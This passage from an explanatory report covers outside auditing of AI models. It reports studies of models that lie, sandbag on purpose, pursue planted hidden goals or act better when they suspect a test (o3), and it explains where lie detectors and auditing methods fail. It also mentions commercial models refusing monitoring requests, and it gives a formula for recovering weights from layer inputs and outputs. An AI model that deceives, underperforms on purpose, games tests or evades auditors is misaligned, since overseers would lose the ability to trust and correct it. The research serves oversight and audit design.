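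The comparison is also somewhat unfair to black-box auditing, because the detector reduces the question and reply to word counts and has no knowledge of the world. A person with an encyclopedia, or a capable language model, would catch the lie about Bishkek at once. The experiment therefore measures how much the hidden layer helps a small detector that can't check facts. That result would be more relevant to lies that nobody outside can check, such as a model's claims about what it knows or wants.

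Most of the gain came from the layer closest to the output, so an auditor might not need the weights. A developer could instead supply one averaged set of activations for each reply, which would count as grey-box access. With the weights already available, running all of these transcripts through the four models took little computing, about two and a half hours of work for one graphics processor.

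### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

A detector trained on only one kind of lie may not recognise another. Goyal and colleagues tested their trained detectors, without retraining, on three other settings from Liars' Bench. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says no. In the second, the model gives such a user the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the third, the model describes itself in the opposite way to how it does under neutral questioning. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the others.

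The wrong-option lies, which consist of a single letter, were the hardest to detect. Detectors with full access were at chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47), and did worse than detectors with only the text and word probabilities (0.57 and 0.56). More training data often lowered scores. Averaged over the models and the unfamiliar settings, detectors with full access fell from about 0.70 with 100 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors adapted too closely to the kind of lie in their training data.

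Some of the better results look weaker after further testing. On Qwen, the detector scored 0.87 at spotting false denials of knowledge. When Goyal and colleagues repeated the test using only denials, some of them honest, the score fell to 0.62. The smaller test contains only 47 honest replies from Qwen, so the figure is uncertain, but the drop suggests that the detector had partly learned to recognise denials, whether or not they were false.

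Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, ran similar tests on Mistral, and used Gemma 2 to compare two ways of representing activations. They added examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the usual training data, and tried the detectors on four Liars' Bench settings, including one where the model has been trained to keep a user's gender secret and denies knowing it. On Mistral, a standard linear detector averaged 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A detector trained on half of each setting and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, but detectors trained on other examples missed it.

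On false denials of knowledge, the standard detector of Moustafa and colleagues scored 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer, which means it usually gave honest replies a higher lie score than lies. Reversing the detector would raise its score to about 0.86, but an auditor with no labelled examples of this kind of lie wouldn't know to reverse it. Goyal and colleagues' detector, also on Mistral, scored 0.68 on the same kind of lie. The two groups used different training examples and detector designs, and those choices alone made one detector misleading and the other moderately useful.

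More varied training data helps detectors handle at least some changes in the data they are tested on. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that detectors with AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests failed badly when the data changed. Once their training data included varied writing styles, they scored about 0.98 on styles they had never seen, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights, though a new style is a smaller change than a new reason for lying. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, also cites critics who warn against treating a detector's score as direct access to what a model believes.

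### Blind auditing games

Detecting lies is easier when the auditor knows to look for them. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran an early auditing game in 2025, using a model they had trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting the system that scored it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed had only API access, as Goyal and colleagues note, while a successful team had the model's weights and training data.

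This result is often cited in favour of white-box access, but the game can't separate the effect of access to the weights from that of access to the training data, which is a form of outside-the-box access. An auditor who reads the training data may find the objective there without examining any activations. The comparison also depends on a single unsuccessful team, and the same people can't replay the game once they know the answer.

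The UK AI Security Institute, with colleagues from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people trained five versions of Llama 3.3. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbaggers. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was.

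The researchers gave the blue team more access in the second phase than in the first:

- With 160 hours of work, the team could read transcripts, try different prompts and train deception detectors on the models' activations. It classified one model of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models.
- With another 80 hours, it could also fine-tune the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

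Reading transcripts and changing prompts produced most of the false accusations, because the harmless models' habits looked suspicious. Taylor and colleagues consider the activation detectors significantly more effective than the black-box methods, and the detectors correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But they also raised false alarms about harmless models, and the team found the results hard to check and therefore hard to trust.

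Fine-tuning was the most useful form of access. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before testing their abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. The training requires permission to change the model, which Charnock and colleagues place in their middle level of access, but outsiders don't need to see the activations.

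The black-box methods had done much better in an easier trial game, where they mostly worked but missed one sandbagger. After the main game, both teams tried further white-box techniques, and some looked promising. The teams already knew the answers, so this is weak evidence that the blue team could have won. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often any method succeeds, because the two games used only one blue team and ten models, all from one original model.

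### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues got around the small numbers by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 and trained four versions of each, for a total of 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular situations, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one additional tool, then make ten guesses about the behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right, and ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

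With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box ones that used a second model to generate many varied prompts. The agent's success rate was 58.0% with a tool that gave the target unformatted text to continue, 53.2% with one that asked the target to write the user's next message, and 51.6% with one that wrote the opening words of the target's reply. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, and the agent often didn't use them.

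Some of the five white-box tools translated activations into words or recognisable features, and the others steered the model towards honesty or confession. On the models easiest to audit, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the half of the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Steering towards honesty hurt performance overall, with a success rate of 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's effort.

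White-box tools did help with some behaviours. One model criticised AI regulation whenever specific laws came up, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because it saw features about AI governance and could ask about them. With a black-box tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. When the agent could prompt the target to write users' messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

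These results count against the claim that seeing the internals is always better, but they depend on how well a fairly small model investigates. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the feature tool pointed directly to the format of competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about code. Human specialists might have followed the clue. The best "black-box" tools also aren't available to everyone. They require control over the prompt format, which a chat window doesn't offer, so an auditor would have to ask the developer for access.

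### Editing o3's reasoning

All of these games except Marks's used open-weight models that researchers had altered. Apollo Research and OpenAI instead experimented on o3, a model the public could use, by editing its chain of thought.

As described earlier, when researchers removed reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning into a chain of thought, the rate fell from a similar 24.5% to 18.6%. Insertion had a weaker effect than removal, perhaps because the reasoning o3 had produced itself came with other thoughts about the situation.

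Editing o3's reasoning in both directions gives stronger evidence than a correlation would. If the only evidence were that o3 behaved better in runs where it mentioned a test, the reason might be that the tests it recognised offered less temptation. Editing the reasoning while keeping the scenario the same largely rules this out. The edits may still have had other effects, since the model wouldn't have written the altered chain of thought itself. Apollo Research's joint statement with AVERI gives the rates but not the number of runs, and the experiment concerns one model.

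An auditor who tested o3 from the outside, in situations where it tended to recognise a test, would have measured a rate of covert actions only a little over half its rate when it did not recognise a test.

### From altered models to leading ones

Leading models differ from the ones in these experiments in size, in how their flaws arise and in who can inspect their internals. The fairness result should carry over most easily, because a gap between two averages is the same kind of quantity in models of any size. The result on falsified answers is less certain to carry over. Goyal and colleagues' classifiers answered only yes or no, whereas a language model writes sentences that usually reveal which question it was answering, so an auditor could notice a reply to the wrong question without seeing any activations. A plausible reply from a safer model would be harder to catch, and none of these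 studies tested that.

Planted flaws could make white-box methods look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that developed gradually. Planted flaws could also make the methods look worse. The red team in the sandbagging game was trying to defeat the blue team, and Taylor and colleagues point out that models like theirs may be harder to catch than models that learn to underperform by accident. If a model reasons in writing about underperforming, its chain of thought may reveal this, but their models had no need to reason about it.

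How much white-box access helps also depends on the kind of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. On models with a racial bias, all three white-box methods helped an auditing agent that already had black-box tools. On models with an age bias, steering lowered the agent's success rate by 0.21. Black-box auditing succeeded more often on models that mentioned their bias more often (correlation 0.79). White-box tools therefore have the most room to help with models that rarely mention their flaws, although AuditBench suggests that they don't always help in those cases.

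The best evidence that detectors work on very large models comes from FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and used it to train detectors for open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights. They tested whether the detectors could tell when an AI agent was secretly working on a task its user hadn't asked for. After each step, they inserted a question such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the detector's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions.

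Those differences are small, and in this setting the detectors' main advantage is that they cost far less to run than a second large model. Hollinsworth and colleagues left some leading commercial models out of the comparison because those models refused too many of the monitoring requests. The detectors had a much greater advantage in a test that black-box monitors can't pass. Two altered models used identical words to deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them was lying. A monitor that read only the text could not have told them apart, but a detector separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

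An earlier study found detectors ineffective in a similar hidden-goal setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues credit their better results to larger and more varied training data and a more powerful detector. Their explanation suggests that detectors fail on unfamiliar lies at least partly because they were trained on too few varied examples. Performance also improved as the models got larger. But most of their training data is artificial, few of the transcripts contain any reasoning, and researchers gave the model its hidden goal.

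Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training set so that others could reuse it. Most of its lies contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so the labels hold whichever model processes the transcript. The detectors can't be reused this way, because each one works on the activations of a particular model. To check a leading closed model, someone would have to run the transcripts through that model, record its activations and train a new detector on them. An outsider can do this only if the developer provides the activations or agrees to run the work on its own servers.

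## Technical designs for inspecting a model without copying it

A developer can't take back a copy of its model's weights after sending it to outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the leak to human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protection.

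Most of the experiments on lie detection and auditing games don't require the researcher to have a copy of the model's weights. The weights can stay on a machine that the researcher can send jobs to but can't copy from.

Evaluators also have information to protect, mainly test questions that a developer could train its model to answer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the problem of protecting both sides' information "mutual privacy" and argues that existing arrangements particularly neglect evaluators' privacy.

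### A supervised room on the developer's site

The oldest solution is a guarded room at the developer's site, where the evaluator leaves phones and storage devices at the door and works on a computer with no outside connection. Governments use these rooms, called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), for classified documents. Apollo Research has suggested using them to prevent theft during white-box audits. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an opinion piece, proposes connecting such rooms to enough computing hardware to audit leading models. It cites past leaks of model weights as motivation, but acknowledges that they didn't come from audits.

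The secure room stops evaluators from taking the weights, but it does little to protect their secrets, because the developer owns the computers and can record what the evaluators type. The developer has to trust its guards and visitors, and the evaluators have to trust that the developer loaded the real model and that the tools on the computers report accurately.

The model runs on the developer's usual servers, so its size is no obstacle, and evaluators could in principle use every white-box method, including fine-tuning. Travel, supervision and security checks burden small research groups most, and only a few people can work in the room at once. On-site evaluation is nonetheless common in nuclear power, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out.

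### Remote access to activations

Researchers can also inspect a model remotely by sending instructions, such as "run these 500 prompts and return the output of layer 30", to a server that holds the weights. The server runs them and returns the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, does this for open-weight models. Because those weights are already public, the service mainly helps researchers who lack the computing power to run large models themselves. A closed model would need the same kind of interface and a way to keep the weights secret.

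The software can already handle very large models. *vLLM-Lens*, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute, copies activations out of vLLM, a program that many organisations use to run language models. In its developers' tests on five open-weight models, the same evaluation took just under two minutes on a model with 27 billion weights and four and a half minutes on Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion weights and ran across four machines. The tool reads only the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, so researchers who want to see the steps inside a layer need a different tool.

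If researchers inspected a closed model through an interface, its developer would see every prompt and request they sent. The researchers would have to trust that the numbers they received came from the right model, and the developer would have to be sure that the researchers couldn't use those numbers to rebuild the weights.

Rebuilding some of the weights can be easy. Many steps inside a layer multiply a list of activations x by a table of weights W to give a new list:

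y = Wx

Suppose x and y each contain d numbers. A researcher who collects d sufficiently different inputs, sets them side by side as a table X, and does the same with the outputs to form Y, has Y = WX. Solving this gives the weights exactly:

W = YX⁻¹

A 5,000-by-5,000 weight matrix has 25 million weights, and 5,000 linearly independent inputs and their outputs are enough to recover all of them. An interface that returned every intermediate value would therefore let a user reconstruct the model piece by piece. Returning only the residual stream makes this harder, because several steps, some of them nonlinear, separate one reading from the next. Even ordinary access leaks some information, and Hurel and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others who extracted part of a commercial language model.

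### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed area of a computer whose hardware keeps programs and data hidden even from the machine's owner. OpenMined, a nonprofit that promotes and builds software for this kind of private computing, lists small enclaves in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, including ARM's TrustZone from 2004, the iPhone 5S in 2013 and Intel's version in 2015. Large AI models run on graphics processors, and OpenMined explains that enclaves on that scale arrived only with the latest generation of AI chips. According to elsiejang1's newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the chipmaker Nvidia began researching these larger enclaves because a single customer asked.

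Enclaves suit audits because of attestation, which lets people outside the machine check what is running inside it. A typical audit would go like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program for the enclave to run, and both read its code.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter of the code.
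3. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement is the attestation.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. If they match, it sends the key that unlocks the encrypted weights. The evaluator makes the same check and sends the encrypted tests.
5. The program runs the tests and releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

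The evaluator never sees the weights, the developer never sees the tests, and a company that rents out the machine sees neither. The evaluator and developer need to trust each other much less, but both have to trust the chip manufacturer and their own reading of the program, since a program that accidentally writes weights into its results file would still pass attestation.

Someone with physical access to the hardware poses a separate threat. *CloakLM* (2026) describes an attacker who plugs a listening device into the connection between the main processor and the GPU and reconstructs the weights from the traffic. Confidential computing, the general name for this use of enclaves, encrypts that traffic, but *CloakLM* adds that the strong isolation depends on every part of the system supporting it. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not support it in October 2025, according to elsiejang1.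 A white paper by Anthropic describes two approaches to the problem, one for AI chips with built-in support and one that connects an AI chip to an enclave on an ordinary processor.

### What an enclave costs when someone looks inside

Enclaves slow ordinary chat very little. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured a delay of just under 1% on a model with 32 billion weights and long inputs. *OpenPcc* (2026), a free system for running models in enclaves, adds a single-digit percentage to the GPU's work on a model with 8 billion weights, beyond what the hardware's own protection adds.

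Reading activations adds more overhead. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights. The test used vLLM-Lens inside an enclave with eight GPUs. The paper gives GLM-5.1's slowdown separately from its timings in seconds, which appear to come from a different model.

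| What ran | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown | Slowdown on GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM with its main shortcut turned off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| vLLM-Lens reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Most of the difference comes from losing vLLM's shortcut for sending instructions to the GPU. A GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor to produce each piece of text. vLLM normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. vLLM-Lens has to turn off this recording because its code for copying activations doesn't run during a replay. The processor then sends every instruction separately, and in an enclave the hardware has to encrypt that traffic.

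The table also shows that the enclave causes less of the slowdown than reading activations does. Reading activations takes about 3.5 times as long as ordinary use without an enclave, and nearly five times as long with one. That would be easily manageable for an auditor running a few thousand prompts, but it might be too slow for one monitoring all of a company's traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the shortcut off only for the layers that someone is reading, which nobody had yet tried. They work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves, so they have an interest in showing that the method is practical, but they report the less favorable figures along with the better ones.

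### Trials with government institutes and a closed model

In 2024 OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the trial used GPT-2, by then five years old, in place of a secret model, and a public set of biology questions in place of secret questions about bioweapons. Each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the evaluation took less than two hours once the files were in the secure enclave. The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on such a procedure, but it protected no real secrets, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges.

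A trial with confidential weights and prompts followed in August 2026. Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its lighter commercial models, into GPU enclaves. AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

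As far as the two published accounts show, nobody in this trial looked at activations. The evaluators sent prompts and got answers, so it was black-box testing with much better protection for the questions. The trial ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators were hiding their questions from the company that owned the machines, and keeping them secret depended heavily on the attestation being sound.

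In its test, Pour Demain read the internals of a very large model whose weights were already public, while Google's trial protected a secret model but did not open its internals. An audit that read a secret model's internals while protecting the model would be a much better test of the idea. OpenMined wants to run a European pilot with an evaluator, a governance organisation and a leading AI developer.

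### Zero-knowledge proofs

Enclaves require trust in a chip manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In an audit, the developer would first publish a commitment, a short string of characters that identifies the weights without revealing them. If the developer later used different weights, they wouldn't match the string. The auditor would then ask for a calculation, such as the model's error rate on a set of questions. The developer would return the answer with a proof that it came from the committed weights. Checking a proof takes far less work than producing one, and the auditor needs no access to the developer's machines.

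This method keeps the weights hidden from everyone outside the company. Its basic form lets the developer see the auditor's questions, because the developer has to run the calculation itself. The method also suits a fixed test better than an investigation, because an auditor who notices something strange in one layer and wants to look at the next would need a new proof at each step.

The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the amount of computation they require. A large model performs billions of multiplications for every piece of text it produces, and the proof has to account for all of them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design for checking what runs in a data centre, keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. Cryptographic methods for computing on data without seeing it have a similar problem. Hazy Research says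 that existing alternatives to enclaves for private chat either lower the quality of the answers or run several orders of magnitude slower. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are a poor way to inspect a leading model, although they could become the best way to confirm a single published score.

### The ICML 2026 proposal

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), combines enclaves with rules about what an evaluator may ask for and take away. It concerns problems that black-box tests can't reliably find, such as abilities that a model suppresses and dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to remove but didn't. The design has three parts:

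- Confidential computing keeps the weights and the tests sealed, as in the trials.
- An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives every evaluator the same set of commands for examining a model. The commands return useful measurements but never the weights themselves.
- A controlled exit checks everything that leaves the enclave and limits how much an evaluator could extract.

A standard interface would save a lot of negotiation. Without one, each evaluator has to write its own program for each developer's model, and each developer has to check that program for leaks. Developers could instead inspect a fixed list of commands carefully and then reuse it. The list might include the functions in Pour Demain's own design, which lets evaluators record activations, steer the model, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which "experts" the model used. Experts are sub-networks, and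 many large models send each piece of text through only a few of them.

To train the lie detector from the earlier experiments, an evaluator could load 3,000 labelled transcripts into the enclave and request one layer's average activations over each reply. If the layer produces 5,000 numbers of two bytes each, the full set is 30 megabytes, and the evaluator could export it and train the detector outside the enclave. Requesting activations from 60 layers at each of 200 pieces of text per reply would produce 360 gigabytes. A sensible exit rule would block that export, so the evaluator would have to train the detector inside the enclave and export only the scores.

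The proposal includes three hardware setups that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more developers will take part. The choice matters because whoever hosts the machines controls physical access to them. The proposal treats the enclave technology as ready for production use, but the interface has not yet been built or tested, so nobody has shown that its commands give away as little as intended, or that they are enough for evaluators to find the problems the proposal describes. The proposal calls for a small pilot facility.

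### What a limit on volume does and doesn't protect

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. If the exit lets an evaluator take away at most 100 megabytes, or 10⁸ bytes, the evaluator leaves with at most

10⁸ / 10¹² = 0.0001 = 0.01%

of that volume. This holds however clever the evaluator is, because 100 megabytes can't contain a terabyte of unpredictable numbers. The limit needs no judgement about what the evaluator is trying to do, which makes it attractive as a safeguard.

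The limit has to apply to all evaluators combined, though, because a hundred evaluators who each took 100 megabytes a day could together take a terabyte in 100 days. A thief might also accept a compressed copy. Developers often compress weights to half a byte each with little loss in quality, which would double the daily share to 0.02%. The limit doesn't control which 0.01% leaves, either. A table of 25 million one-byte weights, like the one in the earlier example, takes up 25 megabytes, so four such tables would fit within a day's limit.

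Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the valuable part can be very short. The number of layers in a model, the way it divides work among its experts, or a new training method might fit into one paragraph of an evaluator's report. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights file can be highly sensitive. After publishing a plan for securing weights, the American research organisation RAND wrote a separate one for protecting what it calls algorithmic insights. The second plan lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. Some of an audit's most useful findings could be such insights, since an evaluator who explains why a model deceives its users may have to describe how the developer trained it.

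Someone has to read the findings before they leave the enclave, and if that person works for the developer, the company can hold back an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. The developer and the inspectors can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on the form of the results, such as one score for each test. The developer then checks only that the results have the right form and can't object to a bad score. The enclave could also keep a signed log of every result, so that outsiders would know when the developer had blocked one. Unexpected findings are the hardest to handle this way, and an independent reviewer would be better placed than the developer to screen them.

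### Is the inspected model the one the public uses?

A developer could give auditors a well-behaved model and sell a different one, a case Goyal and colleagues did not test. The activations would look normal to the auditors because the well-behaved model would have actually produced them.

If the program in the enclave also computes a hash of the weights as it loads them, the signed attestation ties the audit's results to one exact file. McCann-Sayles and Verma say auditors benefit from knowing that they are testing "the correct weights". But to confirm that this file is the model the public uses, the auditor also needs a matching hash from the public service.

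*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the developer and the auditor load the model, the test program and the questions into an enclave, which runs the tests and signs the results. The results go into a public registry, where users can check whether the model they are using is the one that passed. A prototype on Amazon's cloud enclaves ran the benchmarks and got the expected results. Users can't learn much from this method about a service that runs on ordinary servers, so the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves too. Enclaves slow ordinary chat only slightly, which suggests that this is feasible, at least on chips that support it.

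Even then, any change to the weights produces a new hash. This includes compressing them to run the model more cheaply, although the model may behave almost identically, and the small updates that some developers release every few weeks. The registry would need either a new audit for each version or a rule about which changes are too small to matter. The hash would also have to cover filters and hidden instructions, because they affect what users see.

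*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests a way to check a developer's computing without chips that both sides trust. Devices on a data centre's network cables capture evidence of what its computers are doing. The outside verifier receives only hashes of that evidence. The developer keeps the originals, but if it changed them they would no longer match the hashes. Later the verifier picks some items at random, so the developer can't know in advance which ones will be checked. The developer has to load the originals of those items into a secure environment without outside connections, where the verifier's equipment can run the work again and compare the results.

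The number of checks depends on how often the developer cheats. If a fraction f of the public's requests goes to a different model, and each check of such a request exposes the switch, then k random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

One check is enough to detect a developer that swaps the model for everyone, and 300 checks have about a 95% chance of detecting one that swaps it for 1% of requests. The scheme, which has not been built, needs guards and inspectors to ensure that the wiring is correct and nothing bypasses the devices.

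An auditor without any of this equipment could still check whether the public model answers prompts like the audited one. Hurel and colleagues list a similar technique, "behavioural fingerprinting", as a risk of ordinary access, because someone can use it to identify a model from its answers to selected prompts. The auditor's check would probably catch a crude swap for an unrelated model. It would be much less reliable if the public model were a slightly retrained version of the audited one, or if the developer recognised the auditor's prompts and sent them to the audited copy.

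### RUSI's access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues set out to compare the security risks of different kinds of access. They consulted 39 people from AI companies, evaluators, governments and research groups, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and through individual consultations. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. The work covers closed models and outside evaluators, but not regulators or the police. Google provided funding for the project.

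The matrix rates each kind of access against seven security risks and one outcome, weaponisation (using a model to cause real harm). A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm and an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" access makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" access contributes only indirectly. "Rebuilding" means learning enough about a developer's methods to make a similar model.

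| Access to | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Weaponisation | Accidental leak | Stolen logins | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
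| Settings and system prompt | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Every kind of access carries some risk, and the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous. Reading them is less dangerous in several respects, and the risk that it helps someone bypass safeguards is rated lower than for sending prompts. This is a reason to decide on permission to record activations separately from permission to fine-tune.

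The ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to change, and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row. That row's "high" rating for theft is based on someone copying the weights directly, which enclaves and exit limits should prevent. An evaluator who leaves with 30 megabytes of averaged activations poses a much smaller risk than the rating implies. The matrix covers only what evaluators, or people who exploit their access, might do to a developer. It has no column for a developer that deceives the evaluator by substituting a different model.

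For each risk, the report recommends technical, procedural and contractual protections. To prevent theft, developers should use enclaves and environments that block exports, and both sides should log and review sessions, screen staff and agree on when to destroy data. To keep safeguards from being bypassed, the report recommends isolating any fine-tuning, limiting how long testers have access and agreeing on how to disclose findings. Evaluators who discover a dangerous ability would have to tell the developer within a set number of hours, and in return contracts would protect researchers who act in good faith. The developer is responsible for all the technical measures, and both sides share most of the others.

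These recommendations have no separate row for tampering, although the matrix rates it high for anyone who can change a model's internals. Isolated fine-tuning addresses part of the problem. A simple further protection would be for the developer to let evaluators change only a temporary copy of the model and delete it after the audit, so that no alteration could reach the public version.

Some of the most important protections are ordinary security measures that apply to any online service. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and had used them to copy large amounts of data. Attackers could get in just as easily through an evaluator's account. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and a check of the evaluator's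 own security before the developer grants access.

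## The published record of who was given what access

Outside testing of closed models started with a few private arrangements. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups have tested early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the developers, evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements with them, and surveys that the developers fill in.

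### What companies reported in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered survey answers and published documents on how outsiders had tested one leading model from each of eight companies. Five had something to report, and the first five rows of the table cover them. The last three rows come from METR's own accounts of its work.

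| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Access | Length | Who approved publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Queries to versions from before release | Not given | Anthropic could review and redact |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI and the US CAISI | Queries to the standard model, to one with filters off and to one without harmlessness training | Two to three weeks at most | OpenAI, for tests before release; no approval needed for tests of the public model |
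| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Queries with filters off | Three to five weeks at most | Google's own staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Not named | Queries to a model without harmlessness training or filters | More than five weeks at most | xAI could review and redact |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A research academy under China's industry ministry | Queries to a model without harmlessness training or filters | Not given | No approval needed after release |
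| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | METR | Unredacted risk report, internal documents, written answers, one staff interview | About ten weeks | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | METR | Unredacted risk report, draft internal review, written answers | About three weeks | Anthropic, which could veto publication |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Queries to two versions, raw chain of thought, written answers | Not given | OpenAI's communications and legal teams |

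The Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Llama 4 and R1 are open-weight models, so outsiders could examine them, but only after release, when a bad result could no longer stop the developer from publishing the weights.

In an earlier round of its survey, in which OpenAI answered about its o3 model, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the deepest access they had given any outside evaluator before release. They could choose from five levels:

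1. the ordinary interface with its usual filters
2. the interface with the filters off
3. a model without harmlessness training
4. fine-tuning without checks by the developer
5. direct access to read and change activations or weights

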